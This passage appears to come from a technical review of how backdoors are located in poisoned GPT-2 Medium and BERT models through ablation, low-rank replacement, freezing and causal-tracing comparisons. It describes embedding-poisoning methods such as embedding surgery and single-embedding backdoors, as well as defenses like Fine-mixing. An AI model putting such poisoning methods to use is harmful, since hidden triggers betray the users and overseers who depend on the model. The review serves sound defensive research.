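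An early component can have a large, repeatable effect on a behavior without a demonstrable special role in it. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads in turn on a task of copying repeated words. Four of the five heads with the largest effects were in the first two layers. On new examples, their average effect was eight times that of random heads from the same layers, so selection alone did not explain the result. Huang then tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The first run suggested they did, but chance could have produced a difference that large about 8% of the time. In a larger run planned in advance, the figure was 27%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the heads' effect was specific to copying.

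Huang's comparison of measures also explains why the toy model's patching results were so uninformative. GPT-2 Small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so accuracy couldn't show any further harm from an ablation, but the log-probability of the correct answer could. The top-ten count has the same limitation as accuracy when every patch reduces negativity to about zero, though the underlying logits might have made it possible to rank the modules.

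### How a fixed average can do harm

Replacing a module's output with an average has two effects, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. Spoofing happens when the inserted value makes later modules respond as if the prompt were a different one, or unlike anything in training.

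To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a module's output. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. In GPT-2 Small, on the same task of choosing between two names, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean for the median component. About two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of that component was therefore a side effect of the mean itself.

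This affects the size of a result more than its rank. Li and Janson also compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces a module's output with its value on a closely matched prompt. Rankings from mean ablation correlated at 0.83 with rankings from matched prompts. If GPT-2 Medium behaves similarly, layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 could still be distinct from the rest even if the drops are exaggerated.

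The ninth-token average may be a poor substitute at the first token. An MLP's output normally depends on the word and its position, and the first token often has a special role. In many models, attention heads put much of their weight on it when no other token is relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. When *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at only the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared throughout the model. If Lamparth and Reuel inserted the ninth-token average at every position, they may have caused a similar disruption in whichever layer of GPT-2 Medium creates its attention sinks. Heads in later layers would then attend to the wrong tokens, with or without a trigger.

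Inserted values can also activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) demonstrates for several common interventions. Unusual activations are misleading for only some conclusions, and the paper offers no general rule for telling which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring possible warning signs against cases where the correct verdict is known.

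A paper from October 2026 puts the various replacement values on one scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, work with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

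$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ nothing has changed, at 0 the component favors neither prompt, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

For a backdoor, the partner is the same prompt without the trigger. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 with the trigger and 1 without it, and its average over reference texts is 1. Inserting the average gives a dose of −1, which is equivalent to removing the trigger's effect on the neuron. On another prompt, the activations might be 1.6 and 1.4. Inserting the same average now gives a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that matches the absence of the trigger. One ablation therefore applies different doses to different prompts, and the largest go to prompts on which the neuron hardly reacts to the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel's ASR averages over all these prompts.

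### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also make a module look less important than it is, because other modules make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads and to text from across the training distribution, and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

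The clearest example is in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the correct name in the task described above. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the correct name's logit lead over the competing name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Testing one component at a time would therefore have underestimated the importance of both groups.

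In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers the ASR by 0.13 and ablating the layer 3 MLP lowers it by 0.16. Ablating both lowers it by 0.17, less than the sum of 0.29. The two MLPs therefore look more like successive steps on one route, where breaking either step causes most of the drop, than like backups for each other. Another route, or several, must then account for the remaining 0.12. Lamparth and Reuel expected that removing more modules would weaken the backdoor further, but they stopped at two because their low-rank replacements couldn't restore more than that.

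Researchers disagree about what compensation is. The usual description has backup components switching on when the main ones fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some components oppose the main signal all the time, and an ablation only removes what they were opposing. They model the contribution of such a component $r$ as a straight line in the dose,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

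where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component's opposition shrinks as the signal weakens, and can turn into support.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 directions downstream of the main components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Seven heads in GPT-2 Small also fit the pattern. Under both accounts, an ablation table underestimates a module's importance, but they suggest different remedies. An experimenter can measure constant opposition in the intact model, but can detect a dormant backup only after removing the main component. The evidence for constant opposition comes from questions with one-word answers, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the opposition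 also occurs when a model generates longer text, as GPT-2 Medium does after its trigger.

GPT-2 lacks one form of compensation seen in other models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. However, Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is unusually redundant because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. That would help explain why ablating any single module from layer 9 onward didn't affect the ASR. Removing any one of those layers has little effect on GPT-2 Medium's output, even though some of them must turn the trigger signal into toxic words, unless the early layers do this alone.

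*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an extreme case of this, in which several components of a network carry the same signal and no single ablation eliminates the behavior.

GPT-2 Medium's attention modules are probably a case of this kind. The trigger sits at a random point in the prompt and the toxic sentence comes later, so attention has to carry information between them. Yet ablating any single attention module outside the first layer leaves the ASR at 0.23 or higher. The test therefore fails to detect something the backdoor needs, and the small numbers in the attention column can't show that attention plays a minor part in detecting the trigger. Ablating the attention modules of layers 2 to 8 together, and checking the ablated model on ordinary text, would show how much the backdoor depends on them. Repeating the single ablations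 with the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 already removed would help identify what produces the remaining 0.12.

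## Replacing early MLPs with low-rank matrices

Ablation alone can't show whether a module handled the trigger or whether losing it damaged the model more broadly. Restoring a small part of the module's function helps separate these explanations. If the triggered response returns while the other damage remains, general damage probably didn't cause its loss. Lamparth and Reuel tried this by replacing MLPs with matrices of rank 1 or 2, whose output always lies along one or two fixed directions. They call the method principal component projection (PCP) ablation.

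### How the replacement works

An MLP module $f$ takes a hidden state $h$, the vector at one token position, and returns a vector $f(h)$ of the same length. The experimenter runs prompts with and without the trigger through the model and stores $f(h)$ for each. Nobody has to know what the trigger is, as long as it occurs somewhere in the prompts. After subtracting the average, the experimenter uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the stored vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The replacement keeps $r$ of these directions, $a_1, \dots, a_r$, each of length 1:

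$$f_{\mathrm{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i.$$

Each term scales the component of $h$ along $a_i$ by $\sigma_i$. Because the directions come from the module's activations, only the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ are free. Lamparth and Reuel set them with an automatic search, which in the toy models minimized the squared difference between the edited model's responses and the intact model's.

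Take a stream with only two dimensions, one direction $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, a hidden state $h = (1, 0.5)$ and $\sigma = 2$. Then $a \cdot h = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, and

$$f_{\mathrm{PCP}}(h) = 2 \cdot 1 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).$$

With $\sigma = -2$, the output is $(-1.2, -1.6)$. The model adds it to the residual stream. Ignoring normalization, the positive setting triples the stream's component along $a$ from 1 to 3, and the negative setting reverses it from 1 to −1. The component perpendicular to $a$ doesn't change.

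The replacement has about one four-thousandth as many parameters as the original MLP. An MLP in GPT-2 Medium expands a vector from 1,024 entries to 4,096 and then reduces it back to 1,024, which takes about 8.4 million weights. The replacement consists of two directions of 1,024 entries each and two scaling factors, 2,050 numbers in total.

Unlike an ordinary MLP, the replacement is linear, and it reads and writes along the same directions, which are the principal components of the original module's outputs. As written, the formula also omits the average that the principal component analysis subtracted. Setting every $\sigma_i$ to zero would therefore make the module output zero, whereas mean ablation would make it output the average.

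### Restoring the response in the toy model

Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP, the third, or both. They used rank-1 matrices in the model with two sentiments and rank-2 matrices in the model with three. The response in the table is the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words after a positive word followed by the trigger.

| MLPs replaced | Response, two sentiments | Loss | Response, three sentiments | Loss |
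|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 5.46 | 0.23 | 5.50 |
| Layer 1 | 0.35 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 6.21 |
| Layer 3 | 0.35 | 5.46 | 0.23 | 5.50 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 0.35 | 6.06 | 0.24 | 5.79 |

Mean-ablating either MLP had reduced the trigger response to zero, and the low-rank replacements fully restored it. Replacing the third-layer MLP didn't raise the loss, so one or two directions can do everything that MLP does for these simple word lists. Replacing the first-layer MLP raised the two-sentiment model's loss from 5.46 to 6.25. The loss before any training was 7.97, so this undoes almost a third of the improvement from training. The trigger response evidently doesn't depend on most of what the first MLP does.

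Lamparth and Reuel then scaled the fitted $\sigma$ of the first MLP's replacement in the two-sentiment model. The trigger response was 0.00 at 60% of the fitted value, 0.17 at 75% and 0.42 at 110%. Responses to the four kinds of input without the trigger stayed at exactly 0 or 1 at every setting. The edited model could therefore lose its response to the trigger and still continue a negative sequence with negative words, which the mean ablations had left in doubt.

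This does not require a separate mechanism for the trigger. If the matrix controls how strongly the model expresses sentiment in general, changing $\sigma$ will first change the model's output on inputs that fall between positive and negative. In the two-sentiment model, the trigger could simply be a positive word, with poisoning having moved its embedding part of the way toward those of the negative words.

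The exact match at 0.35 is also less impressive than it looks, because the search had one free parameter and only one response to fit that was far from 0 or 1, the response to triggered inputs. The three-sentiment model has two such responses, one when the trigger follows a positive word and one when it follows a neutral word, and its search had two free parameters.

Reversing the first of those two factors was more informative. With it at −1.2 times its fitted value and the second at half, the response after two negative words fell to 0.08, while the response to the trigger rose to 0.41 after a positive word and 0.68 after a neutral one. In this model, then, the trigger is more than a slightly negative word, because the matrix could suppress ordinary negativity while strengthening the trigger's effect. The loss on the poisoned data was lower with these settings (5.83) than with the fitted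 ones (6.21), even though the model now continued negative pairs wrongly. The two-word tests may not represent the longer sequences in the data well.

As a control, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second layer's attention module in the three-sentiment model with a rank-4 matrix. Halving its four factors changed the response from 0.23 in the unedited model to 0.30, and increasing the first factor by half gave 0.26. They conclude that the method does not create the backdoor by itself. The result does show that a tuned matrix cannot control the response equally well everywhere in the network. But it was an easy test, because mean-ablating the same module had not weakened the backdoor. A harder test would put random directions into the first MLP's replacement and tune their factors in the same way.

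### Partial restoration in GPT-2 Medium

In a backdoored GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel simultaneously replaced the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, each with a rank-2 matrix. They did the same in the original, unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium to see whether they could build a backdoor from the parts they had identified.

| Model and edit | ASR | Toxicity without the trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, intact | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
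| Poisoned, both MLPs mean-ablated | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Poisoned, replacements tuned up | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| Poisoned, replacements tuned down | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Unpoisoned, intact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.35 |
| Unpoisoned, both MLPs mean-ablated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.43 |
| Unpoisoned, replacements | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.44 |
| Unpoisoned, replacements and altered trigger embeddings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 3.44 |

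In the poisoned model, mean ablation had lowered the ASR by 0.17, and the low-rank matrices recovered 0.07 of that, or 41%. The loss on ordinary text stayed as high as after ablation, and toxicity without the trigger didn't rise. Of the things Lamparth and Reuel measured, the edit strengthened only the response to the trigger, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop in ASR under ablation to general damage.

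The size of the recovery is uncertain. With the 100 prompts assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap between 0.12 and 0.19 could be about 0.05. Choosing the scaling factors for their effect on the ASR also tends to inflate the measured ASR. A test on prompts not used in the tuning would correct for this.

With other scaling factors, the ASR fell to 0.07, lower than after mean ablation. A negative factor can cause this by subtracting a trigger signal that other modules have already written into the residual stream. Omitting the average could also be the cause, because doing so changes more than the trigger signal.

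More than half of the lost response did not return, possibly because the original MLPs used their nonlinear step for it. The response may also depend on directions that the matrices left out, since principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a model can use a direction with little variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy and a hard feature. The top two components of its internal representation were enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but with fewer than four it identified the hard one no better than chance. The early MLPs of GPT-2 Medium also handle word identity and grammar, so a trigger could easily rank below the top two components.

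The result in the unpoisoned model is weaker still. The replacements alone produced an ASR of 0.03. This rose to 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also made the trigger words' embeddings more like that of a swear word, an idea they took from earlier work on poisoned embeddings. They count this as support for a mechanism that combines embeddings with early MLPs. But the gain from the altered embeddings is equivalent to three more fully toxic outputs in a hundred, and they report no result for altered embeddings without the replacements. A word whose embedding partly resembles that of a swear word might lead to some toxic text even without the replacements.

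### What such a matrix can contribute

The formula limits what the replacements could have done. For two prompts with hidden states $h$ and $h'$ at the same module, the outputs differ by

$$f_{\mathrm{PCP}}(h) - f_{\mathrm{PCP}}(h') = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,\bigl(a_i \cdot (h - h')\bigr)\,a_i.$$

If two hidden states don't differ along any of the $a_i$, the matrix gives identical outputs for both. A replacement can therefore amplify or reverse a distinction in its input, but can hardly create one. In the earlier example with $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the states $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 1.1)$ both have component 1 along $a$, so the matrix gives them the same output, whereas an MLP could have neurons that respond to only one of them.

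Where the replacements restored the response in GPT-2 Medium, something upstream must therefore have distinguished triggered prompts from others. For the layer 2 MLP, the candidates are the embeddings, both layer 1 modules and the layer 2 attention module. For the layer 3 MLP, the layer 3 attention module is also a candidate. This suggests that, at least for the restored part of the response, the model detects the trigger in the embeddings or the first layer rather than in the two replaced MLPs. In the toy model, only the embeddings and one attention module are upstream of the first MLP. The trigger there is a single word at the last position, so its embedding is the most likely source of the distinction.

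A matrix can still convert a marker of the trigger into a change in the output. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream marks the presence of the trigger and the second pushes the output toward toxic words. The state $(1, 0)$ then has the marker but no push. With $a = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\sigma = 2$, the matrix outputs $2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96)$, which adds a push of 0.96 toward toxic words. The matrix has done part of the readout without detecting the trigger. The original MLPs of layers 2 and 3 may have done something similar, in which case ablating them would weaken the backdoor even though the detector was intact.

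A linear replacement also doesn't prove that detection was complete before layer 2. The three-token detector described earlier needed an MLP's threshold to separate the full phrase from near misses. A linear matrix can enlarge the gap between their scores but can't apply the threshold. The MLPs of layers 4 and 6 remained in place, and ablating either had also lowered the ASR, so they could have applied it.

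Phrases that nearly match the trigger would test this. If layers 2 and 3 normally help to tell "albert and james" from "henry and james", a model with linear replacements should respond more often to the wrong phrase. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) shows why such inputs matter. It simplified the internal representations of transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on inputs that required systematic generalization. In some cases only the original generalized, and in others only the simplified version did. An ASR on the exact trigger phrase measures agreement only on inputs like those in training.

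### Similar output from a different mechanism

Tuning makes it even harder to infer what the original MLPs did. The search chose the $\sigma_i$ because they produced the right responses, without checking them against the MLP's output. Success therefore shows that a small linear map in that place can produce the behavior, but the original MLP might have produced it differently.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tested matrices that translate GPT-2 Small's intermediate hidden states into predictions. Cutting a trained full-rank matrix down to rank 64 raised its error, measured as the divergence between two sets of predictions, by 54%. A matrix trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full-rank matrix's. The low-rank matrix was therefore a different solution rather than a compressed copy of the full-rank one. Two very different matrices can give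 nearly the same predictions because they need to agree only on the activations that actually occur, and only in ways that affect the output.

PCP ablation is more constrained than that, since its directions come from the module it replaces. A direct check would also be easy. On each triggered prompt, an experimenter could measure the component of the original MLP's output along $a_i$ and compare it with $\sigma_i (a_i \cdot h)$. Close agreement across prompts, including those without the trigger, would suggest that the matrix describes something the MLP does. If the values disagreed but the matrix still restored the ASR, the search would have found a different way to produce the same response.

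### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Lamparth and Reuel present the replacements as a way to verify where the backdoor is. Many interpretability papers similarly edit a component that seems responsible for a behavior and, if the behavior changes as expected, take that as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption behind this reasoning on factual knowledge and found that it failed.

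They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they located the stored information by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the words naming the subject and then restores the MLP activations of a few neighboring layers. They then rewrote the fact with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP. For example, ROME can make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

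Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predict how well an edit works. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to rewrite where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last. In further tests that erased facts, strengthened them, or forced the correct answer from a noisy prompt, tracing never explained more than about three additional percentage points of the variation.

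In their view, tracing shows where a representation carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. Because these are separate questions, they do not conclude that the tracing was wrong. An edit in one layer may override what several others have accumulated, so a successful edit alone does not show that its location was necessary or the best one, or that the same edit would fail elsewhere. They tested only two models and simple facts, and caution that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

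Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism for this. An MLP's activations may differ between two prompts along one direction that doesn't affect the output, while another direction could affect the output but has the same activation on both prompts. Intervening along a mixture of the two uses the difference in the first to activate the normally dormant second. In GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between two names, an intervention along one such direction in an MLP reduced the logit difference by 47%. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output cut this reduction to 13.5%, and patching the MLP's entire activation didn't reduce the logit difference at all. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also show that rank-one edits like ROME's are nearly equivalent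 to interventions of this kind, so such edits should work in many MLPs whether or not the fact is stored there.

The matrix that turned a trigger marker into a push toward toxic words works similarly, because its one direction mixed the two. PCP ablation is probably less exposed to the problem than ROME, because it doesn't search for directions that change the output and it reads from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. They found a direction there that passed their tests. Its effect on the logit difference was 141%, and 128% after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads can't read.

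*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) is the most direct challenge to confirmation by editing. Wang and Veitch chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful than the same edits to random heads did ($p \approx 10^{-8}$), which most readers would take as strong evidence of location. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random sets were often as good as the chosen ones, and both were about as good as fine-tuning across all heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, an optimized edit to that head alone did equally well.

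By this standard, the control on the toy model's second attention module is weak support for a location in the MLPs, because it resembles the comparison between simple edits that turned out to be misleading. For GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel report no replacements at other depths. Testing their claim would require keeping the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 mean-ablated, adding a tuned rank-2 matrix at layer 10 or 15, and checking whether the ASR also rises from 0.12 to about 0.19. If it did, the restoration would not be specific to early layers.

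The analogy with truthfulness is limited because an edit can make a model more truthful by shifting every answer in the same direction, while a backdoor edit has to affect only triggered prompts. The replacements in GPT-2 Medium met that condition, with toxicity at 0.01 without the trigger. A matrix at layer 10 could meet it only if a usable trigger signal still reached that layer with the two MLPs removed. Success would at least show that the signal is available there, which would help explain how the model carries it.

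Location does seem to matter when edits are tested more strictly. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Edits guided by tracing methods that use only the model's output often did no better than updating the whole model, which confirmed the doubts about those methods. But Guo and colleagues also located the MLPs that look facts up, in the case of athletes by finding the layers at which a simple classifier could suddenly predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state. Editing only these MLPs changed the answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions more reliably and made the old answers harder to restore by retraining. The equivalent for a backdoor would be to find the layer at which the trigger signal appears, edit the modules that write it, and test the result on reworded triggers and after further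 fine-tuning.

How well tracing predicts the best place to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still succeeded well past the layers tracing had identified. Three localization methods agreed with one another in both models, so unreliable localization doesn't explain the difference. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localization alone was a weak predictor of an intervention's effects, and that first trying the intervention at low strength was much more informative.

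A failed edit is also weak evidence that a behavior is computed somewhere else. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) looked for the layers that write a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. In all five models tested, the sign was determined mostly in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a single direction from the residual stream flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong signs, depending on the model and task. This almost always failed in Phi-4, although that model's circuit was as well localized as the others, because about 15 layers wrote the same sign redundantly. Similar redundancy could explain the incomplete recovery in GPT-2 Medium. If several early layers contribute to the trigger response, two small matrices would restore only part of it, even in the right place.

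## Restricting which parameters training may change

Freezing is applied during training, whereas ablation and low-rank replacement change a model that already has a backdoor. The experimenter holds some weights at their original values, fine-tunes the rest on the poisoned data, and measures the resulting backdoor. This shows where a model can learn a backdoor, which may not be where the backdoor forms when all weights are trained.

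A frozen module still processes every token with its old weights, and other modules can learn to use its output. If a backdoor forms while the MLPs are frozen, training didn't have to change them, but the finished backdoor may still depend on them. A weaker backdoor is harder to interpret, because training may have needed to change the frozen weights or may only have needed more time with them frozen.

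### Frozen modules in the toy model and in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel found that the toy model can learn a weak backdoor without changes to its MLPs. This took 50% more training, and the share of negative words after the trigger was 60% lower. A 60% reduction from the unrestricted models' shares of 0.35 and 0.23 would give about 0.14 and 0.09.

The reverse experiment froze everything except the embeddings and the first MLP, and it produced some of the strongest backdoors. The attention heads had to be present but could keep the weights they had before poisoning. This is the most direct evidence that changes to the embeddings and an early MLP can be enough to create a backdoor. However, the toy trigger is a single word at the last position, so attention doesn't have to combine trigger words or carry information from earlier positions. The experiment also trained the embeddings and the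 MLP together, so it doesn't separate their contributions.

Lamparth and Reuel repeated the poisoned fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium with different modules frozen. They again measured ASR as the average toxicity probability on triggered prompts.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | ASR | Toxicity without the trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| MLP 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.24 |
| MLP 13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
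| MLP 16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3.24 |
| MLP 22 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Embeddings and MLPs 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.25 |

The rows for MLPs 13, 16 and 22 weaken the support that the last row seems to give the early-layer claim. Freezing any one of these three MLPs during training cut the ASR by half or more, at least as much as freezing MLP 2, even though mean-ablating any of them in the finished backdoored model had no significant effect. The freezing results alone would suggest that the backdoor depends on every MLP tested.

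Lamparth and Reuel reply that freezing a module changes what training can optimize, so the backdoor may develop in a different place. That would explain why freezing MLP 2 doesn't especially weaken the backdoor, since training can build the detector in a neighboring layer, but not why freezing MLP 13 weakens it at all. In the model trained without restrictions, the backdoor worked about as well when MLP 13's output was replaced by an average. Unless the original MLP 13 disrupts the backdoor more than that average does, a backdoor of nearly full strength was possible with MLP 13 frozen, but training failed to find it.

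One possible reason is that three passes over the data were too few. Freezing also delayed learning of the backdoor in the toy model, and a behavior that appears in only 3% of the samples may be among the last things a model learns. But one MLP holds only about 2.4% of GPT-2 Medium's weights, and freezing it didn't slow the improvement on ordinary text.

Chance could also explain why the unrestricted model has the highest ASR. Lamparth and Reuel report no repeated runs, so the comparison uses only one unrestricted model. If freezing made no difference, that model would still have the highest ASR of the six one time in six. Fine-tuning several unrestricted models with different random seeds would show whether 0.29 is typical.

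The evidence on embeddings is also weak. An ASR of 0.10 is barely distinguishable from the 0.14 for MLP 2 alone, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05 with the 100 prompts assumed earlier. Lamparth and Reuel did not test freezing only the embeddings. Even that test would be ambiguous in GPT-2, which uses the same table to embed tokens and to turn the final vector into logits, so freezing the table would restrict both steps.

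The freezing results therefore neither add support for trigger detection in the early layers of GPT-2 Medium nor refute the ablations, which tested a different model after training. Lamparth and Reuel suggest freezing an MLP as a partial defense that takes little effort, and this suggestion doesn't depend on where the trigger is detected.

### Backdoors in a single word's embedding

The idea that embeddings matter came from attacks on text classifiers. Most of these experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer in which each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. A small classifier on top assigns a label, such as positive or negative. A backdoor in this setup only has to change one label, whereas a backdoor in GPT-2 Medium has to make the model write a toxic sentence.

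Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied models that a victim downloads and then fine-tunes on clean data. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers because the victim's data would seldom contain them, so fine-tuning would barely change their embeddings. They replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the desired label, such as "great" for positive reviews. They call this embedding surgery, and Lamparth and Reuel borrowed the idea to alter trigger embeddings in GPT-2 Medium. Kurita and colleagues normally followed the surgery with poisoned training, using a loss designed to make the backdoor survive the victim's fine-tuning.

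They measured the share of negative reviews that the model labeled positive once they had inserted a trigger. With fine-tuning settings that tend to erase backdoors, the results on film-review sentences were:

| Attack | Negative reviews labeled positive |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| New embeddings only | 30–39% |
| Poisoned training only | 10–51% |
| Both | 50–63% |

The ranges cover attackers with the victim's own dataset and attackers with only a similar one. New embeddings alone produced a partial backdoor, and they improved the backdoor made by poisoned training in every case. When the attacker had only Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of the victim's data, new embeddings alone worked better than poisoned training alone.

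If only the embeddings are changed, the model's only detector for "cf" is the embedding table lookup. The new embedding represents the string as a strongly positive word, and the unchanged layers process it as they would any such word.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that one embedding can hold a complete backdoor. They started from a BERT classifier already fine-tuned on clean data and adjusted only the trigger's embedding, 768 numbers out of roughly 110 million. At each step, they moved the vector to make the attacker's label more likely, then rescaled it to its original length. On film-review sentences, the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered texts from other classes that receive the attacker's label, reached 100%, the same as when they trained every weight. Accuracy on clean text stayed at 92.55%. The model's output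 can't change on text without the trigger, because every weight it uses is the same as before.

The attack didn't require data from the classifier's task. When Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into text from Wikipedia, the resulting embedding had an attack success rate of at least 98.6% on each of three sentiment datasets. The length of the training texts mattered more. An embedding trained on the short film-review sentences worked on only 73% of the much longer Amazon reviews, where the trigger has to outweigh more words. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) adapts the method to settings where many participants train a shared model.

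Yang and colleagues' backdoor shows that a backdoor can depend on modules that training did not change. The attack changes only one row of the embedding table, but the trigger's vector still has to pass through twelve layers before it affects the label, and ablating an early MLP might well break that path. An experimenter who had only the ablation result could attribute the backdoor to an MLP that the attack never altered. The same could happen in GPT-2 Medium if poisoning changed the embeddings of "albert" and "james" and the early MLPs passed the change on.

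### Cleaning the embeddings

If a backdoor is partly in the trigger's embedding, a defender might remove it by restoring that embedding. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, proposed a way to do this without knowing the trigger, again for BERT-base. The defender needs the original pre-trained model and calculates how far fine-tuning moved each word's embedding. For word $i$, let $\delta_i$ be that change and $f_i$ the word's frequency in ordinary text. The suspicion score is

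$$s_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}.$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, the change in a word's embedding grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, because common words receive more updates. A trigger is rare in ordinary text but frequent in the poisoned data, so its embedding changes more than its frequency in ordinary text would predict. Each word can therefore be scored by dividing its embedding change by the logarithm of that frequency. In one backdoored model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs 10,000 times could move by 0.9 and still score below 0.1, while a trigger that occurs fewer than 20 times would have moved by about 1.3.

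Zhang and colleagues reset the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values. They also reset a random selection of the model's other weights and then fine-tuned briefly on clean examples. Across seven attacks, the average ASR on three sentiment datasets fell from 100% to between 12% and 18%, while accuracy fell by about two points. Fine-tuning alone left the ASR at practically 100%. A small clean dataset is unlikely to contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on it hardly changes the trigger's embedding.

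These numbers combine two kinds of reset, so they don't show how much of each backdoor was in the embeddings. Yang and colleagues' attack changes only one embedding row, so restoring that row recovers the original classifier exactly. If a backdoor was trained into all the weights, restoring the trigger's embedding may leave much of the mechanism in place.

*Apple of Sodom* (2022) describes a backdoor in models that convert whole sentences into vectors, and this backdoor is almost entirely outside the embedding table. The paper tests the location by swapping parts between a backdoored model and a clean one. Triggered sentences produced much the same vectors as in the clean model when only the embedding table came from the backdoored model, but they produced the backdoored vectors when only the other layers did. Replacing the embedding table would therefore leave this backdoor intact. The evidence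 is a two-dimensional plot rather than a success rate, but the clusters are clearly separate.

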